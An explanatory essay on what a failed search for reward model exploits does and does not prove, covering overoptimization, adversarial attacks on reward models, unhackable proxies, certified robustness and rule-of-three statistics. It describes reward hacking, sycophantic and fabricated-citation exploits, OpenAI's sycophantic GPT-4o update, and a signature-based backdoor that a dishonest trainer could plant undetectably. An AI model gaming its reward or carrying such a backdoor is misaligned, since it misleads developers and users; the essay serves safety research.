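# What a failed search for reward model exploits establishes about safety

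## Reward models, exploits and failed searches

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other AI systems when they want qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or good judgment. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

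A reward model's score only approximates what people want, so a system that learns to raise it can produce bad responses that score well. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call the responses exploits. A team may search the reward model for exploits before a training run, and sometimes it finds none. How much a failed search should reassure the team depends on how it searched and how hard it then optimizes against the reward model.

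### How comparisons become a score

Reward modeling starts with a person, or an AI model standing in for one, comparing two responses to the same prompt and marking the better one. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response. The label does not record the reason, which might have been the name, the extra length or the courteous caveat. A reward model fitted to thousands of such labels will learn whatever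 regularities they share.

The standard tool for turning labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model $R$ gives two responses to a prompt $x$ the scores $R(x,y_1)$ and $R(x,y_2)$, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}.$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by lowering, for each pair, the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice. The network is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs one number.

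The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the result, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. A score of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### Optimizing against the score

Researchers call the AI system being trained the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution that assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The reference policy is the system before anyone optimized it against the reward model, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good examples.

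Developers use the score in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, they have the policy write responses, score each one, and update the policy to make higher-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this loop. Many rounds of it can move the policy far from where it started. In best-of-N selection, developers leave the policy unchanged, draw N responses from the reference policy, score them all and keep the top one. Both methods shift the output toward whatever the reward model scores highly, and the size of that shift is the optimization pressure.

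The usual yardstick for it is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the optimized policy from the reference policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response has become than it was under the reference policy, averaged over the new policy's responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that the policy has not changed. If the reference policy answers some prompt in a peculiar way one time in 100, and after training the policy answers that way half the time, with the probabilities of all other responses shrinking in proportion, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.99)$, or about 1.6 nats.

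The example's divergence of 1.6 nats is small. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so 1.6 nats corresponds to best-of-13. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to place its experiments at about 6 nats for N = 1,000 and 10 nats for N = 60,000. A shift that is small on this scale is therefore enough to make a rare kind of answer appear half the time.

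But it need not do so. If the peculiar answer outscored all others, actual best-of-13 would select it only about 12% of the time, with almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimization across methods, because in their experiments reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar effect. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 nevertheless subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

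### Why errors matter more under pressure

Sampling from the reference policy reveals a reward model error only as often as that policy produces responses that trigger it. Optimization changes how often those responses appear, and makes them more frequent if the error is an undeserved high score.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in a setting where the true score was available. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized against the small models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

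Not every reward model error makes true quality fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward model whose scores are all off by the same constant. Its rankings are still correct, so best-of-N selects exactly what the true reward would select. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and noise are independent and both normally distributed, some of the optimization pressure selects for noise, in proportion to the noise's variance. With equal variances, only half of the apparent gain is real, but true quality still never declines. The decline they observed therefore requires error that depends on true quality, or distributions that are not normal.

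The most likely cause is reward model error on the responses that optimization leads to. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism: strong optimization pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model's training data barely covered, where the score depends on superficial correlates of quality. More data extends the range of useful optimization, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a theoretical model, then tested with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The useful amount of divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 nats more.

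A small reward error can also have widespread effects in production. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, the signal tended to score responses with these words above responses to the same problem without them. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without the personality prompt, where OpenAI had not applied the reward. A reviewer who saw a single "little goblin" in a sample before training would have had no reason to record it as a problem.

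### Exploits, generators and judges

A search needs a definition of what it is looking for. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count an attack on a reward model $R$ as successful when it yields two responses to the same prompt such that

$$R(x,y_1) > R(x,y_2) \quad\text{while}\quad J(x,y_1) < J(x,y_2),$$

where $J$ is the verdict of the judge, whose standard the reward model was supposed to capture. The reward model puts $y_1$ on top, the judge puts it below, and $y_1$ is the exploit.

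The definition is too generous if taken literally, because two nearly equal responses will satisfy it by chance, and no reward model ranks every close pair correctly. Bukharin and colleagues therefore added a stricter test for their experiments with a gold reward model as judge. It requires $y_1$ to score above the average response of the reference policy on $R$, and more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average on the gold reward. One attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the loose definition and on none under the strict one. A clean result is harder to interpret under a stricter definition, since fewer responses count as exploits and it is easier to find none.

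Real exploits range from the absurd to the plausible. Bukharin and colleagues got high scores from leading reward models for responses without any punctuation and for responses with random text in the middle. *HARVE* (2026) pairs 1,203 good responses with hacked counterparts that look more like ordinary bad work, many of them in law, policy and compliance. Some of the hacked responses cite authorities that do not exist or do not support the point. Others leave out a required step of the reasoning, agree too readily with the user, answer a neighboring question, or cover a factual error with polished prose. Such flaws can be harder to notice than missing punctuation, and it takes a lawyer, or at least an attentive reader, to see that a legal argument has reversed the burden of proof without saying so.

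A search for exploits has two parts. A generator proposes responses, and a judge decides whether the high-scoring ones are actually bad. The simplest generator samples from the reference policy; more aggressive ones edit existing text or train a separate policy to attack the reward model. The judge may be a person, a strong language model or, in experiments, a gold reward model. The statement "we found no exploits" could mean that the reward model has none within reach, that the generator never proposed one, or that the judge failed to recognize one that was proposed.

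Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacking policy, added around 1,000 of the exploits it found to the reward model's training data, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and they stopped. Since the same method had succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading reward models, its failure is some evidence that the retrained model is harder to exploit. But the result covers only one kind of attack with one search budget, meaning the samples, compute, time and access available to the search.

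### Ten thousand clean responses

A team that has trained a reward model might run a more modest search before optimizing a policy against it. The team picks 500 prompts, draws 20 responses to each from the reference policy, and has a judge check all 10,000. It finds no exploits, which it defines as responses that score above the average for their prompt and that the judge finds clearly bad.

The team would like to conclude that it can go ahead because training against this reward model will not teach the policy to produce exploits. It has observed only that a judge found nothing wrong with 10,000 responses from the reference policy, which nobody had yet optimized. If those responses were independent draws and none was an exploit, then exploits make up at most about 3 in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses, with 95% confidence. But training will optimize the policy for high scores,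 and the resulting policy may give most of its probability to responses that the reference policy almost never produces. A larger sample also doesn't help if the judge, like the reward model, overrates confident prose.

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reports that before release, offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. The parallel is loose, because OpenAI's checks examined a trained model, while the team in the example is examining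 a reward model before training. If anything, this weakens the team's position, because it has not yet seen the policy it wants to vouch for.

Red-teaming is the practice of having people or programs attack a system to find its flaws. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, states that failing to identify risks this way does not imply that the risks are low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when the searchers have limited access or resources. It adds that results can vary with the team's makeup and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available.

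Despite the warning, the team's 10,000 responses still provide some evidence. If a search would very probably have found an exploit had there been one, finding none is good evidence that there isn't one. A random sample of 10,000 responses would very probably include an exploit that the reference policy produces once in a hundred responses, but it would have only about a 1% chance of including one produced once in a million.

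## Average-case and worst-case claims about a reward model

When a search finds no exploits, readers first have to decide whether the result is meant to support an average-case or a worst-case claim. An average-case claim concerns how often exploits occur under a stated distribution of outputs. A worst-case claim is that no output in a stated set is an exploit, so how demanding it is depends on the set. The team with 10,000 clean responses can make a worst-case claim about those responses if it trusts its judge, but the claim is of little use because nobody was worried about those particular responses.

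Four claims cover most of what people want from a clean result. They run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Exploits make up at most a small, stated share of the reference policy's responses | A random sample of those responses, checked by a reliable judge |
| Search | This procedure, with this search budget, finds no exploit | Repeated runs of the procedure |
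| Training | The planned training run will not lead the policy to exploits | Pilot runs, a cap on optimization pressure, checks during the run |
| Absence | No response to any prompt is an exploit | A check of every possible response, or a proof |

The claims are only loosely ordered by strength. The absence claim implies the other three, but a search that tries only strings of random characters could find nothing even if the reference policy produces an exploit in one of every fifty answers. A determined attacker may also find an exploit that training would never have reached.

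### Evidence for each claim

A random sample, like the team's 10,000 responses, is the right evidence for the claim that exploits are rare. The upper bound it gives on their frequency applies only to the prompts and the policy the team sampled from, so a new set of prompts requires a new sample.

The search claim is close to a record of what the team did. But most searches involve chance, so a second run might find an exploit even if the first found none. If a search succeeds in 20% of runs, a single run will find nothing 80% of the time, but ten independent runs will all find nothing only about 11% of the time. Repeating the search therefore supports the search claim. To draw a conclusion about the reward model, the team also needs the detection rate, which is the probability that the search finds an exploit when the reward model has one. The team can estimate it by running the same search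 on reward models with known flaws.

The training claim concerns policies that do not exist yet. The closest thing to direct evidence is a pilot run with the same reward model, optimizer and prompts, in which a judge reads responses at intervals. Capping optimization pressure also helps, and Aouad and colleagues describe a KL budget fixed in advance as the consensus recipe against over-optimization. A cap lets some of the reassurance from an ordinary sample carry over to the trained policy, although training weakens the bound. A search that finds no exploits is also evidence if it optimizes against the reward model at least as hard as training will. All this evidence is specific to the planned run, so a team that later doubles the number of steps or relaxes the KL penalty has to justify the claim again.

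The claim that a reward model has no exploits is much harder to establish than a claim about its average behavior. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about $10^{470}$ different 100-token responses to a single prompt, so nobody will ever check them all.

### Why a search cannot establish absence

Even a very large search cannot by itself rule out an exploit among the responses it did not test. Suppose a search has scored a billion responses and the judge found no exploit among them. A second reward model could agree with the first everywhere except on one bad response outside that billion, to which it gives the highest possible score. The search would have produced the same record with either model, so the team cannot tell from the record which one it has. Ruling out the second model takes either an assumption about how reward models behave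 between the tested responses or a proof based on the network's weights.

A proof would need a formal statement of what makes a response bad, which developers lack. In experiments, a gold reward model can substitute for that statement, but the proof would then show only that the reward model's scores never contradict the gold model's, not that it never rewards bad responses.

There is also little reason to expect the absence claim to be true. Under the loose definition of an exploit, it is false for any real reward model. Under a stricter definition it could be true, but neural networks in general have a poor record of resisting adversarial attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR.AI, describes all current machine learning systems as vulnerable to such attacks, including game-playing systems as strong as AlphaZero.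 A reader who was nearly certain that some exploit exists should remain nearly certain after a search finds none.

### Unhackable proxies

One could hope to sidestep the question by training a reward model that is imperfect but safe to optimize anyway. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They compare a proxy reward with the true reward across a set of policies. Write $V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $V_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under each. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

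$$V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{while}\quad V_{\text{true}}(\pi) > V_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then improve the proxy reward but lower true quality. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that no improvement on the proxy can lower true quality.

A small example shows how fragile this property is. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards 1, 0 and 0. Policy A always gives response $a$, policy B always gives $b$, and policy C always gives $c$. The proxy ranks A first and ties B with C, which never contradicts the true order, so the rewards are unhackable on these three policies.

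Policies can also mix responses. A policy that answers $a$ 30% of the time and $c$ the rest earns a proxy reward of 0.3 and a true reward of 0.6, while policy B earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. An optimizer that moves from B to the mixture raises the proxy reward and loses 40% of the true reward. The proxy is therefore hackable even though it has no pairwise exploits, meaning that it never scores a worse response above a better one. Even a proof of the absence claim would not make every step of training safe.

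Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalizes the example to decision problems with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, some policy and every small adjustment of its probabilities), then two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them is trivial and gives every policy the same value. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions rank policies differently, their contour lines cross, and near a crossing there is always a small change in policy that raises one reward and lowers the other.

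The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, such as all those within some margin of the best proxy score. It also applies to the set of all nearly deterministic policies, and to the set of all policies within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every response some probability. The last set is covered because it includes every sufficiently small adjustment of the reference policy. A KL limit may keep losses small, but an imperfect proxy remains hackable within it.

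The results are more favorable for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that each policy always cleans the same rooms. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. The theorem guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but gives no reason to think that fitting a network to preference labels will produce one.

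From these results Skalse and colleagues infer that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Hackability follows from the theorem, at least for the policy sets it covers, but the conclusion about safety is too strong, for reasons they partly give themselves. Hackability means that a harmful step exists somewhere, not that an optimizer will take it. In the example, an optimizer that runs to the end arrives at policy A, which is best under both rewards. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behavior that scores very well on the true reward but badly on the proxy. They remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across behavior of this kind, such as solving climate change.

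Later work uses a standard closer to the training claim. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behavior. A team with a trustworthy judge could estimate this correlation from an ordinary sample. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, under which such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The three-response proxy passes this test because its maximum is policy A. A policy that writes an occasional exploit but is better on average than the reference policy would also pass, so a team that cannot tolerate occasional exploits would need a stricter test.

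### Backdoors that no efficient search finds

Even a thorough search can miss an exploit that exists. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to show how a dishonest trainer can build a classifier with a hidden flaw that no efficient test will reveal. In the paper's example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy checks on held-out applications, but the trainer can sell customers a way to alter a few digits of an application so that the classifier always approves it.

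The construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a valid signature for any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. The trainer takes an honest classifier and adds a verification routine that treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. The routine overrides the honest classifier's output if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the honest one.

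The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to invert) exist. Nobody has proved this, though most modern cryptography relies on it. The proof also limits the tester to polynomial time, because a tester with unlimited computing power could try every input. In the basic version, the tester can query the classifier but not look inside, where the verification routine might be visible. For two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result under other hardness assumptions. Even a tester who has all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell a backdoored network from an honest one. In this stronger result, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

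Their results concern classifiers, but the signature trick would work as well with a score. A reward model could give its top score to any response that contains a valid signature. The absence claim would then be false, but no feasible search would reveal the exploit.

Training is no more likely than the red team to set off the backdoor, unless someone slips signed responses into the policy's data. A training run is also an efficient procedure that lacks the key, so if it regularly produced signed responses, it would be forging signatures, which the assumption rules out. The danger is that someone who has the key could use it to set off the backdoor deliberately.

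The result therefore shows that a reward model can contain exploits beyond the reach of search, but it is not an estimate of how often reward models do. It requires a malicious trainer to add the mechanism, since nothing in fitting a network to preference comparisons pushes it to develop a signature verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from naturally occurring adversarial examples, which anyone may find and use without a key. The known exploits of ordinary reward models are naturally occurring, and Bukharin and colleagues' attack found plenty of them. The backdoor result matters most to a team that downloads its reward model from someone it has no particular reason to trust.

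### What certified robustness offers

Certified robustness replaces the failed search with a proof, but only for inputs near a given one. The proof shows that the model's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance, whatever method an attacker uses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) explains randomized smoothing, the most widely used technique for large models. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the most common output. If that output leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can change it.

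For text, the random alteration can consist of blanking out words. Suppose a response has $n$ words, each copy keeps a random $s$ of them, and an attacker changes $d$ words. The probability that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

$$\Delta_d = 1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

When a copy keeps none of the changed words, the original and altered responses look identical, so an attacker who changes $d$ words can shift the vote share by at most $\Delta_d$, the probability that a copy keeps at least one of them. With two possible verdicts, the majority verdict cannot change if its share exceeds $0.5+\Delta_d$. Suppose each copy keeps 10 words of a 100-word response, and 95% of the copies yield the same verdict. Changing five words gives $\Delta_5\approx 0.42$, so the threshold is 0.92 and the verdict is guaranteed to stay the same. Changing six gives $\Delta_6\approx 0.48$, which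 raises the threshold to 0.98, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds on this bound. It fills the blanks with synonyms, so that the model reads a complete text, and discards copies whose meaning has drifted. Its certificate still covers a set number of changed words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies against insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, and adjusts the share of words it deletes to the length of the text. It reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate is up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than with earlier methods.

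For a reward model, the certified verdict could be which of two responses it prefers. A certificate would then cover far more texts than any search could. Replacing up to five tokens in a 100-token response yields about $2\times10^{31}$ texts, and the proof would cover all of them. This would defend against attacks that make a few small edits to a response. But the certified region is still a negligible fraction of the $10^{470}$ possible responses, and there is no reason to expect exploits to lie inside it. For example, a legal memo built on invented precedents can be a completely different text from any good memo on the same question.

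A worse problem is that a certificate guarantees a stable verdict even when a small edit within its radius turns a good response into a dangerous one. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in advice about a drug alters a single word. If a reward model prefers the correct advice to some mediocre alternative, with a certified radius of five words, then it provably prefers the tenfold overdose as well. A larger radius would add to the problem. The technique began in image classification, where a small amount of noise normally leaves the right answer unchanged, but a small edit to text can change it.

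Ono and colleagues apply the idea to the reward model's parameters instead of the response. During training, a response that scores above its group's average becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely. For each response, they compute how much the weights of the reward model's final layer would have to change for its score to cross the average, and they reduce the influence of responses whose scores would cross easily. In most of their settings, this method gave the best results as measured by a gold reward model. It makes the training claim more plausible, since fewer updates depend on unstable scores. But a stable score may still be wrong. If the reward model's internal features don't capture a missing step in an argument, no small change to the final layer will expose the error.

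Goldwasser and colleagues consider smoothing as a remedy for backdoors and find the same limit. Smoothing neutralizes a backdoor if the change that triggers it is much smaller than the smoothing radius, but a trainer who knows the radius can build a backdoor that requires a larger change.

### Whether a worst-case guarantee is worth seeking

Neither search nor certification establishes that a reward model has no exploits. The best-known argument for wanting such a worst-case guarantee comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), he defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. Average-case evidence is poorly suited to such events, because a system that fails once in a million responses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*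 presents his view as requiring a model to always behave acceptably but to perform well only on average.

Christiano points out that an exhaustive search would, in principle, provide the guarantee. Before each real episode, developers would run the system in every possible environment and ask a judge whether anything catastrophic happened. If so, they would add the case to the training data with a penalty and start over. A competent learner would eventually stop causing catastrophes. But the number of environments grows exponentially, so Christiano replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary trained to find catastrophic cases. When the adversary can no longer find any, the hope is that none will occur in the real world either. He wrote at the time that the approach had serious problems and could not work alone, though it might in combination with other techniques. He also required a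 judge more competent than the system under test, since a capable system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person.

Christiano's argument is about how a deployed system behaves, so it doesn't transfer directly to a reward model. Even with a flawless reward model, a policy could misbehave in situations that training never covered, and it could behave well despite a flawed one if training never reached the flaws. A team deciding whether to start a training run could reasonably reply that it needs only the training claim.

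Christiano's later work gives that reply some support. *Low stakes alignment* describes situations in which no small number of decisions matters much. He argues that average performance is enough in these situations because developers can keep retraining the system on the cases that arise. The goal is to stay within about $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ of the total value that an aligned system would achieve over $T$ decisions, where $\rho$ is the most value that a single decision can lose and $k$ is the number of decisions that pass before retraining catches up. Such bounds are provable for simple (convex) learning problems, and he gives heuristic reasons to expect something similar from neural networks.

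A training run can fit this description well. A bad response the policy writes during training reaches no user, so $\rho$ is small, and developers can stop the run, correct the reward model and go back to an earlier version of the policy. But $k$ is small only if someone is checking the policy during the run. If a team first looks at the policy after the run has finished, $k$ is as long as the run. Frequent checks also don't help against exploits that the judge can't recognize, and Christiano warns that a low-stakes world can still deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

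The reply also assumes that the reward model is used only during training. Some teams keep using it afterward, for example to pick the best of N responses to each user's prompt. The prompts then come from the public, including people who would benefit from a bad answer, so evidence about the training run no longer covers the responses that the reward model scores.

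## What zero exploits in a random sample shows

If a random sample contains no exploits, one line of algebra gives an upper limit on how often exploits occur, but most of the difficulty is in the assumptions.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the reference policy's responses are exploits, and the judge recognizes every exploit. Then the probability that $n$ independent responses contain no exploit is $(1-p)^n$. If 1 in 1,000 responses is an exploit, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, while a sample of 10,000 has a less than 1 in 20,000 chance.

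To get an upper limit, find the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983, in the medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no major vascular injuries. By the rule, the true injury rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest published series and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

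For the team with 10,000 clean responses, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, a sample this size would come up clean less than 5% of the time. That is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what the team believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows the effect of prior beliefs with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A new contrast dye for X-rays has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%. That is twelve times the known risk of the old dye, and few doctors would think the new one likely to be so much worse. Starting from a belief centered on the old dye's risk, Winkler and colleagues get a best estimate of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%.

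The choice of starting belief matters less with 10,000 draws, but it still matters. If the team starts by treating every exploit rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it gets an upper limit of 0.03% and a best estimate of 0.01%. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives an upper limit of 0.019% and a best estimate of 0.005%.

The upper limit is a cautious figure for deciding whether to start training, but not for every purpose. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper limit as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while their best estimate put it at 5.3%. The team could make the same mistake when deciding whether training caused an exploit that turned up during it. Taking 0.03% as the background rate would lead the team to underestimate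 the chance that training was the cause.

### Twenty responses to the same prompt

The rule assumes independent draws, but the team drew 20 responses to each of 500 prompts, and responses to the same prompt tend to share faults. If a prompt asks for praise of a bad poem, many of the 20 responses may be flattering, while probably none will be if it asks for the boiling point of water.

Survey statisticians account for such groups with the design effect, $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of responses per prompt and $r$ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. This is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average, and dividing the sample size by it gives an effective sample size. With $m=20$ and $r=0.1$, the design effect is 2.9. The 10,000 responses are then equivalent to about 3,450 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.09%.

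This correction is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the chance of a clean sample depends on how exploit rates are spread across prompts, which a single correlation cannot capture. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial model, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also uses for benchmark questions that come in groups. In this model, each prompt has its own exploit rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same correlation of 0.1, it gives the team an upper limit of about 0.055%. The design effect is too pessimistic here because a sample stops being clean after one exploit, however many more the same prompt would have produced.

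A bigger problem is that the team cannot know $r$, because a sample without exploits contains no information about whether exploits cluster. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) deals with the same problem in a sample of almost the same size. Dentists and health workers gave 2,424 children 10,249 fluoride treatments, with no adverse events related to the varnish. The paper reports upper limits on the rate of such events for three assumed correlations between treatments of the same child: 0.035% for a correlation of 0, 0.092% for 0.5 and 0.148% for 1. These figures match a sample of 8,548, the number of treatments after which staff reached a parent. The team should likewise count only the responses that its judge read.

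Other tests of language models suggest that a correlation of 0.1 is optimistic. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each, under two prompts. The correlation between attempts at the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.74. These figures may be too high for exploits, because the researchers sampled at a low temperature, which makes repeated answers more alike, and because passing a coding test isn't a rare event.

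Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied something closer to the team's case. They gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to a small Google model, Gemma 3n E4B, and sampled five responses to each. Only 0.63% of the responses, about 180, were unsafe. These came from just 84 prompts, whereas random scattering would have spread them across nearly 180. A beta-binomial model fitted to these counts gives a correlation of about 0.48.

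For the team's 500 prompts with 20 clean responses each, the upper limits are as follows:

| Assumed correlation | Limit by design effect | Limit by beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.09% | 0.055% |
| 0.48 | 0.30% | 0.16% |
| 0.74 | 0.45% | 0.29% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Prompts can also resemble one another. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much a model's score on 100 math problems varied from one draw of problems to the next. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The design effect underestimated this increase by about a fifth until Qiu accounted for the limited supply of templates. But coding tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04. If the team's 500 prompts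 came from 50 templates, each group of related responses would contain 200 responses instead of 20. A correlation of 0.1 within those groups would leave about 480 effective draws and an upper limit of 0.6%.

### More responses or more prompts

Drawing more responses per prompt cannot make up for prompts that the team never tried. Suppose that 1 in 500 prompts asks for a legal memo with precedents, and that the reference policy always responds with invented precedents that fool the reward model. A random set of 500 prompts will include no such request 37% of the time, whether the team draws 20 responses to each prompt or 2,000. The rule of three also applies to prompts. If none of 500 produced an exploit, prompts that reliably do so could still make up to 0.6% of the population they came from.

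Twenty responses are also too few to show that an individual prompt is safe. A prompt that leads to an exploit 2% of the time will produce none in 20 responses about two times in three. In Broadwater and Broadwater's tests of Gemma, 5,610 prompts produced no unsafe response in five samples, but 214 of them produced at least one in a separate run of 150. The overall rate of unsafe responses stayed at 0.63%, so the small samples had measured the average well, even though they missed most of the prompts that could produce an unsafe response.

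The team would have learned more from 10,000 different prompts with one response each. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited repeat runs on the same problems would narrow the confidence interval on a typical model's score by only 14%, and that if new problems cost nothing, one run per problem gives the most precise score for a given budget. New coding problems are expensive because someone has to write and verify them. But a team about to train a policy usually already has thousands of prompts, so its main expense is the judge, who charges the same to read 10,000 responses whether or not the prompts repeat.

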